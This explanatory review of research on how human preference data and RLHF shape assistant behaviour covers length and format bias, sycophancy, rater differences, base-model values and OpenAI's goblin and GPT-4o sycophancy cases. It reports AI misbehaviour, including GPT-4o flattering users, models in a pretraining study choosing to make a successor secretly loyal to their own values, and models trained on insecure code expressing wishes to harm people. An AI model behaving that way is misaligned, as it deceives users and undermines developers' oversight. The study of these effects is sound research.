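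WebGPT's preference data favoured longer answers the least, yet its reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models' confidence stayed low on most pairs during training. Where confidence was high, the predictions mostly followed length, even when that made them wrong. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern to learn from noisy data. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation for WebGPT but left a reward model that was barely more accurate than guessing, though the loss of discarded data may be part of the reason. For RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation, so a reward model can favour long answers even when its training data no longer do.

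Sometimes raters are right to want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. It also argues that a correction aimed only at length can redirect training towards other features, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. Replacing raters with rubrics doesn't remove the bias towards length. In one set of rubrics the paper cites, 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and longer answers tended to meet more of them.

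In some of the newer data, formatting affects raters' choices more than length does. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 points at equal length on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. In the Community Alignment dataset, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered that chance by 48 points. Individual raters also differed most on this preference, and an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices would score bullet points higher even for that minority.

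Reward models can have preferences that people don't share. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested reward models and language models acting as judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). The models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordier ones 60.1% of the time. On vagueness and jargon, their preferences differed from human ones more than half the time. More careful rating wouldn't fix an error that arises when the reward model is trained on the ratings.

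There is less evidence about an answer's opening words. Lambert lists "prefix bias", in which the beginning of an answer disproportionately affects the choice, among the common problems in preference data, but he doesn't give its size. For tone, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds slightly more joy and affection in chosen answers and slightly more anger in rejected ones. It describes the bias towards length as modest, and finds that none of length, sentiment or politeness predicted choices well by itself. Researchers are still working on these biases in current reward models. *BiasReducer* (September 2026) targets length, formatting, emoji, hedging and sycophancy.

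### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues studied the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the public preference data from Anthropic's early assistant. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and used a regression on those features to predict which answer the rater chose. The regression was 71% accurate, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so these ratings reward both accuracy and agreement, which conflict when the user is wrong.

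To see what happens then, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. That figure makes the reward model look worse than it was, because the correction gave no explanation, while the agreeing answer was the one that another reward model rated most persuasive out of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

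Sharma and colleagues also had crowdworkers choose between answers that agreed with a misconception and answers that corrected it with an explanation. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had not written the prompts, so they had no belief of their own to defend. Their mistakes seem to come more from failing to spot persuasive falsehoods than from liking flattery, and better-informed raters could make fewer of them.

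Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, but the analysis of HH-RLHF didn't account for this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The method matched the majority verdict of three human judges on 92% of 299 test examples. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

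| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, where the preference for agreement shrinks or reverses when a moral claim is invalid. It fits Chatbot Arena much less well, because visitors there favoured agreement most when the user's moral claim was invalid. Their preference also roughly doubled between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9 over the same change in stakes.

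A small average can also hide a preference for agreement that training would amplify. In many pairs, the two answers agreed with the user equally. In the remaining pairs, raters chose the answer that agreed more with the user 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. This is close to the 60% preference that training can amplify to 98%, according to the formula for the optimum. The comparison is only rough because real answers differ in many other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also raise the possibility that, if most users in a dataset are right, raters may reward agreement for good reasons and the reward model may still learn to favour agreement in general.

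### Confidence and hedging

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. They report that raters preferred the more assertive answers and gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency in their overall preference scores. Assertiveness also distorted raters' judgements when they marked errors. Asking raters separately about accuracy won't necessarily correct the overall score, because a confident tone can affect both.

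HH-RLHF shows a similar leaning. Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting a question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points, and raters preferred direct advice to a clarifying question. But in PRISM, where the organisers encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, stating a definite opinion lowered an answer's chance of winning by 8 points, and declining to give any opinion on a controversial subject lowered it by 14. Those raters seem to have wanted a balanced discussion.

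Instructions can push raters the other way. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward "epistemic humility", and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved, although the researchers thought the pumpkin would most likely explode.

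### Whose preferences they are

The raters behind these datasets were recruited and instructed differently. OpenAI selected InstructGPT's raters partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups, and over 96% of the data they worked with was in English. Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose to take part and vote for whatever they like. Community Alignment hired raters in five countries through a data-labelling company and told them to rely "solely" on their own opinions. One of them completed 249 conversations, and unless developers reweight the data, that rater counts for more than someone who completed only a few.

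Preference datasets sometimes contradict each other. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered that chance by 31 points, the largest effect Movva and colleagues found there. In the examples behind this result, they saw correct refusals of toxic requests lose to unsafe answers. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets, but standard RLHF cannot represent the conflict between them.

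The LMArena result is one of the few that researchers have traced from the ratings into a reward model. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the original votes, and it picked the safe answer in a safety test only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest signs of this preference and trained again, the score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the test's other subjects. Those votes had therefore affected what the reward model learned.

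Preferences also vary between raters within a dataset. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that some preferences differed by raters' country, gender or politics, although individuals disagreed more about formatting than about any other feature. Studying such differences requires individual ratings, which publishers often omit. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives the example of HelpSteer2, for which NVIDIA first published only the average of five raters' scores and later added the individual scores. The paper also compares choosing raters to sampling people for a survey, where a narrow or undisclosed sample can bias the result.

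Outsiders can't check the sample for the most popular assistants. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the data, and as of 2026 no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The public datasets may therefore reveal little about the people whose judgements shape today's leading models.

### Values from the base model

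A reward model gets some of its preferences from the language model it was built on rather than from raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They gave reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

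The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Psychologists have lists of words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and about communion, such as "friends" and "family". Llama-based reward models ranked the agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and the communion words lower. For questions about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as expected if the scores reflect what the models favour. The effect was medium-sized. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assigned to these words before any post-training, so the leanings go back at least to the text the models first learned from.

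The researchers tested whether human preferences would override them by training their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Further experiments suggested that largely removing the gap takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

These tests used mostly one-word answers, and Christian and colleagues did not train assistants against the reward models, so it is unclear how much of the difference a user would notice. More preference data doesn't always remove the difference. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma, and after training on 100,000 preference pairs they still differed from both the Llama and the Gemma versions. Another team trained Llama and Gemma reward models with a method designed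 to preserve more of the original language model, and these still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs.

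## Models compared before and after training on feedback

Raters' preferences affect users only if training passes them on to the assistant. Researchers can see what feedback adds by training copies of one base model in different ways and comparing their answers, but few have done this with real human ratings. Most of the experiments separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining (the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text) more clearly than they separate the effects of human feedback from those of the rest of post-training.

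### InstructGPT at each stage

Ouyang and colleagues had raters judge answers from four versions of the same model: plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a prompt that showed it how to follow instructions, GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning, and InstructGPT, the version after reinforcement learning. To find a good prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour writing candidates, and the team kept the one whose answers scored highest on the reward model.

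Raters preferred each version to the one before it. At the full size of 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 85% of the time, over the prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, and over the supervised model, which lacked only the feedback stage, 73% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. Following instructions evidently mattered more to them than a hundredfold difference in size. The second, unscreened group of raters preferred InstructGPT about as often, though they may have shared the first group's tastes.

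InstructGPT also did better on some measures of accuracy. On tasks that should use only a supplied text, such as summarising, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often, although the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. When the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to give a truthful but uninformative answer, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood confidently. These figures compare InstructGPT only with GPT-3, so they don't show whether the example answers or the ratings caused the improvement.

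Training on feedback also lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, until the researchers mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. They called this loss an "alignment tax". Bai and colleagues, by contrast, reported that training on human feedback improved their models on almost all the language tests they ran, so the method doesn't always cause such a loss.

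### Better answers with less variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested whether the feedback stage helps with requests unlike those in training. They compared three methods on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model: supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, and best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model. Best-of-16 involves no further training, so it helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning.

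In one task, models learned to summarise Reddit posts using human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues, and were then tested on summarising news articles. In the other, models learned to follow general instructions and were then tested on two less familiar sets of requests, the harder of which required several steps in sequence. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer.

RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every test set, but it generalised better only where its scores fell less on unfamiliar requests. When the test moved from Reddit posts to news, both methods' scores fell by about the same amount. They also fell about equally on the easier set of unfamiliar instructions, although RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons with the supervised model rose by about 3.5 points. RLHF's scores fell much less than the supervised model's only on the multi-step instructions. Lambert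 writes that RLHF "generalizes far better across domains" than imitation does, but these results support his claim only for the largest change in the requests.

The instruction experiment may also overstate the benefits of RLHF. Models trained with RLHF tend to write longer answers, which language models acting as judges often rate higher. Human feedback also influenced the supervised model indirectly, because it learned by imitating OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. The experiment therefore measures what more feedback adds to a model that already imitates one trained on feedback.

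RLHF also made summaries less varied. The researchers generated 16 summaries for each of 500 texts and measured how much the summaries differed. RLHF's summaries were much more alike than the supervised model's in both wording and meaning, though a third measure, based on how often sentences contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different texts were also slightly more alike after RLHF, as if the model had settled on one style. Best-of-16 sampling did not make summaries of different texts more alike, so the reward model can't be the only cause.

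Raising the KL penalty lowered both quality and variety in this experiment, although according to the formula for the optimum, a higher penalty should preserve more of the starting model's variety. Kirk and colleagues could not explain the loss of variety and found it only in summaries. Their instruction-following models showed no clear difference in variety, possibly because the measures suit short texts. They still suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be better for tasks such as story writing, where variety matters.

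### Does post-training teach ability or only style?

OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes the model's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that prompts alone could not easily bring out. It argues this from the small scale of the training, which used less than 2% as much computing power and data as pretraining.

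In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took this idea further with the superficial alignment hypothesis. If alignment mostly teaches a format, a small number of good examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 varied prompts with answers in a uniform style, and trained it without human ratings. Crowdworkers compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other models, and judged LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003 and 43% against GPT-4.

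LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number. The comparison with text-davinci-003 is weaker evidence that human ratings are unnecessary, because text-davinci-003 had a different base model. LIMA also learned some caution from 13 examples in which the answer refused all or part of a harmful request. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent.

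*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) examines which words change after training. An assistant such as Llama-2-Chat writes an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers give the base model the question and the answer so far, and check how highly it ranks the assistant's next token. Across 1,000 answers, the base model ranked the assistant's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. In one answer about a Chihuahua, the base model ranked most of the factual words first, including the breed's name and the details of its weight and length.

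The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly stylistic. They included "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and words that begin a list, an apology or a refusal. The differences were greatest near the start of an answer. *Nudging* (2024) reports a similar pattern for larger models and finds that base models and assistants differ most where the base model is uncertain.

Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-Chat, which went through RLHF, with Vicuna, which has the same base model but went through supervised fine-tuning only. The two differed from the base model on a similarly small share of tokens, many of them the same, so imitation can produce much of an assistant's manner. But Lambert lists Vicuna among the early models whose developers aimed for behaviour like ChatGPT's, so it may have copied a manner that human feedback had helped to create.

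A small share of tokens can still make a large difference to the answer. A single changed token near the beginning can turn a helpful answer into a refusal. In this test, the base model only continues text that the assistant has already started well. If it agreed with the assistant on each token with an independent probability of 77.7%, the two would write the same first 20 tokens less than 1% of the time.

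Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same manner from base models without further training, using a prompt with general instructions and three example answers in an assistant's style. On their tests, base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning, and Llama-2-70b-chat, which had gone through RLHF.

However, tests of chat may hide differences in ability. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of a Llama-3 model on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. On a school maths test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% of the answers right and the maths copy got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same test, using the instructions from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%.

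The researchers also varied the number of examples. Improvements in format levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number rose into the thousands. They also report that models can learn facts that emerged after their pretraining ended, and that post-training for reasoning helps them use those facts. Post-training can therefore teach more than style, but this training was all supervised and used no ratings.

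Lambert takes a middle position, which he calls the elicitation theory. He argues that the base model determines most of what a finished model could do, and that post-training brings it out. He compares the base model to a Formula 1 chassis, which a team keeps all season while making the car much faster by improving the parts around it. His example is the rise in OLMoE Instruct's benchmark scores after new post-training. A few thousand examples can transform a model's performance in chat, but he thinks the LIMA paper drew too broad a conclusion from this, because the gains don't always carry over to harder tasks.

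Heavy reinforcement learning also challenges the elicitation theory, which Lambert expects to hold only for lighter post-training. By his figures, DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1, about 5% of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the base model. By 2026, a single experiment on reinforcement learning methods could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. But much of this growth in reinforcement learning comes from training with verifiable rewards, so it isn't evidence that human ratings teach a model new abilities.

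Smaller experiments also suggest that imitation and reinforcement learning teach different things. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model learned the form of an answer from a little supervised training on structure alone, then improved its reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeats the token comparison on reasoning and maths problems. It finds that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change different kinds of words, and that much of the change from supervised fine-tuning concerns what to say and how to present it.

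Part of the disagreement comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a version that researchers can measure. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with the model's help:

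$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}.$$

The program includes whatever adapts the model to the task, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to its parameters. The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers built programs in several ways and measured their lengths and scores.

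For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong results. The researchers also tested two models, Olmo3 7B and SmolLM3, before pretraining, after it and after post-training. Strong results first became possible after pretraining, but typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right, since pretraining supplies much of the ability and post-training makes it far easier to use. However, the measured lengths are only upper limits, so shorter programs may exist for the pretrained models. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback from the rest of post-training.

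### Other sources of an assistant's behaviour

An assistant's behaviour may also depend on what its pretraining text contained about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. For two versions, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it dilemmas with two possible actions. In one dilemma, the model could design its successor to follow its developers' goals or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

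| Text about AI in pretraining | Dilemmas that the synthetic documents covered | Dilemmas that they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through identical post-training: supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the covered dilemmas, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with extra documents about well-behaved AI. The difference must come from pretraining, because nothing else varied. After post-training, the model pretrained with extra documents about badly behaved AI also chose the misaligned action less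 often than the one pretrained on ordinary text.

The experiment shows that post-training doesn't always erase what a model learned earlier, but it doesn't show how well full RLHF would have done. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse and toxic content rather than dilemmas like these, and the cost of pretraining limited the team to one run per version. An assistant's choice between two written actions is also weak evidence of its tone or of how it acts in longer tasks.

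As a more general explanation, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence that the Assistant is the sort of character who would give that answer.

This would explain some puzzling results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people, as a malicious character might. This effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, since writing it then suggested only obedience. Marks and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity linked to a model's identity as an assistant. The same pattern exists in the base models, where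 it seems to represent helpful human characters.

No experiment has yet distinguished the persona explanation from the human feedback explanation, and both could be true, because human ratings could select the character. Marks and colleagues note that Claude expresses joy after solving difficult technical problems, although they know of no training that directly rewards this. Ratings might still reward it indirectly, since the chosen answers in some preference data show slightly more joy and affection than the rejected ones. A direct test would apply the same human ratings to base models that had learned different characters. Tice and colleagues came closest to this test, but they used DPO and did not measure warmth or other aspects of manner. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their explanation is, and Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes the source of models' character traits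 as "poorly understood".

The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes a way to shape behaviour without new human ratings. Developers write down the traits they want, and a model generates relevant questions, answers them and ranks its answers by how well they fit the traits. A trait could therefore reach the finished assistant without appearing in any human preference data.

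AI feedback may still carry human preferences indirectly. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced AI feedback as a way to train for harmlessness, but its contributions list credits a researcher with helping to collect human feedback. Models used as judges can also reproduce people's choices quite closely. In the LIMA evaluation, GPT-4 agreed with crowdworkers 78% of the time, while crowdworkers agreed with one another 82% of the time. Developers could separate the influence of human preferences from that of AI feedback by training one copy of a supervised model on people's choices and another on a model's choices under a written specification. Anthropic has not published such a comparison for Claude's character.

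### Which stage the experiments credit

Outside researchers have trouble running the missing experiments because few open models have come with their full human preference data. Open groups could not afford the necessary data budgets, which Lambert puts at roughly $100,000 to $1 million. The evidence is therefore strongest for behaviours that researchers can study with example answers or automatic checks, and weakest for those that require human ratings.

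| Behaviour | Stage with the best support | Main evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Supervised fine-tuning | Raghavendra and colleagues found that improvements levelled off after about 100 examples | Firm for the basic form of an answer; weaker for heavy use of lists and headings, which raters favour |
| Tone | Supervised fine-tuning, with some effect from feedback | Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat changed many of the same words; Kirk and colleagues found a narrower style in summaries after RLHF | Moderate for imitation; weak for the warmth that Lambert credits to feedback |
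| Refusals | Supervised fine-tuning can be enough for many | LIMA responded safely to 80% of sensitive prompts after 13 relevant examples | Weak, because the test was small and had no matching model without those examples |
| Confidence | Post-training as a whole | InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at declining to answer when unsure, but sometimes hedged too much | Weak, because the comparison combines imitation and feedback |
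| Knowledge | Pretraining | Lin and colleagues found that base models would have chosen most factual words themselves | Fairly firm, although post-training can add facts |
| Reasoning | Pretraining, then supervised examples and verifiable rewards | Accuracy rose with more worked examples and with rewards for correct answers | Firm for post-training as a whole; little evidence for human ratings |

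## Behaviours traced to rewards in deployed systems

Developers can run checks that outside researchers can't, because they have the rewards, the intermediate versions of each model and the records of how people use it. OpenAI has published explanations tracing two unwanted habits in ChatGPT to its own rewards. One was a burst of flattery in April 2025, and the other, explained a year later, was a tendency to mention goblins. The reward in the flattery case included user feedback. OpenAI doesn't say whether human ratings contributed to the goblin habit.

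### The goblin investigation

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause. The search began in November 2025, when users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, and the cause could not be determined from the figures alone.

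The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users pick a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a habit that came from a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

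The clustering could also have come from the personality's system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. The prompt told the model to be playful with language and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Those instructions might lead a model to mention goblins even without any reward for doing so.

OpenAI therefore examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Comparing answers to the same task was important because a task about fantasy games might otherwise have raised both the number of goblins and the score. OpenAI doesn't give the number of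 datasets or the size of the difference in scores. Answers that mentioned goblins were probably also more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the words themselves.

That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also appeared in ordinary answers. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a behaviour it learns under one prompt can carry over to others.

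Later training could reinforce the habit, because OpenAI reuses its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. It found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Further checks identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics too, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A model trained on such examples could pick up the habit by imitation, without being rewarded for it. Anyone who compared GPT-5.5 before and after reinforcement learning might therefore have blamed supervised fine-tuning for a habit that began with a reward.

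The investigation is weakest on whether the habit disappears without the reward. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions by GPT-5.4 dropped. But retiring a personality that supplied two-thirds of the mentions would reduce them even if the system prompt alone caused them. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5's training had already begun. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to Codex's instructions, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. A stricter test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training included the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI reports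 no such comparison.

OpenAI also never says that people supplied this reward. It could have come from a language model that graded answers against a description of the personality, from a reward model trained on human choices, or from something else. The case is good evidence that a reward can create a habit its designers didn't intend, but it isn't evidence about raters' tastes, because raters may never have preferred answers that mentioned goblins.

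Outsiders could confirm the habit but not its cause. Gizmodo's *Never talk about goblins* describes a Google employee's chat logs, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins several times in one day. *Goblin mode 24 hours later* reports a small test in which five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, were each asked ten times what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the later models never did. Ten answers per model are far too few to detect a word that is still rare after its use has nearly tripled.

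### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The software developer Willison (2025) called the first explanation "relatively thin" and likened the second to a good report on a service outage.

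According to the longer account, OpenAI scores each answer during reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weights given to these signals shape the finished model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks that users' ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, a preference that also appears in some of the public data.

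A made-up example shows how changes can be harmless one at a time and harmful together. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points above the frank one. If the thumbs signal gets a quarter of the weight, the frank answer still leads by 0.25 of a point. Now suppose another change cuts the frank answer's lead under the main reward to 0.6. The frank answer would still be ahead without the thumbs signal, but adding that signal puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.05. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, that lead makes the flattering answer about 12 times as likely as the frank one, if the two started out equally likely. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

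OpenAI's tests failed to stop the release. Its standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. That trial was badly suited to catching the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the reward. If users enjoy flattery, it raises both the reward and the trial results. The check that Bai and colleagues ran with two reward models had the same weakness.

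Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer some updates to volunteers first. In the earlier post, it said it would revise how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It did not say in either post that it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

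This case is much more directly relevant to human feedback than the goblins are. But a thumbs-up differs from the comparisons in InstructGPT because it rates a single answer and comes from the person who asked the question, if they choose to click. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own prompts are especially likely to reward agreement. The rollback is consistent with this but does not test it.

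The evidence about the cause is weaker than in the goblin case. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part". Restoring the old model reversed every change at once, so it couldn't show how much the thumbs signal had contributed. OpenAI had tested the changes separately before combining them, but those tests didn't measure sycophancy, so they couldn't show which change increased it.

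### "Delve" and other favourite words

Human feedback is also a popular explanation for chatbots' vocabulary. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million scientific abstracts for words whose use had jumped between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason such as a new virus. They found 21 such words, including "delve" and "intricate", that ChatGPT-3.5 also used significantly more than scientists did when it wrote abstracts.

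Juzek and Ward then looked for the source. The words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and other scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so ChatGPT was probably not just reproducing the frequencies in its pretraining data. Another theory was that raters in countries such as Nigeria had passed on words from their own variety of English. Juzek and Ward found no sign that the 21 words are especially common in any variety, though their samples were small. Their experiment on whether people prefer abstracts that contain the words was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have become wary of "delve".

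A year later, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested the human-feedback explanation again in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to two versions of a small Llama 3.2 model and had each write a continuation. One was the base model, and the other, Instruct, had gone through post-training that included DPO. Instruct used the verb "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base model. The rise for "nuanced" was steeper, from 0.6 to 51, although the base model's rate rests on only one or two occurrences. A few of the increases were accidents, including the one for "radar", which arose because several of the abstracts happened to be about radar.

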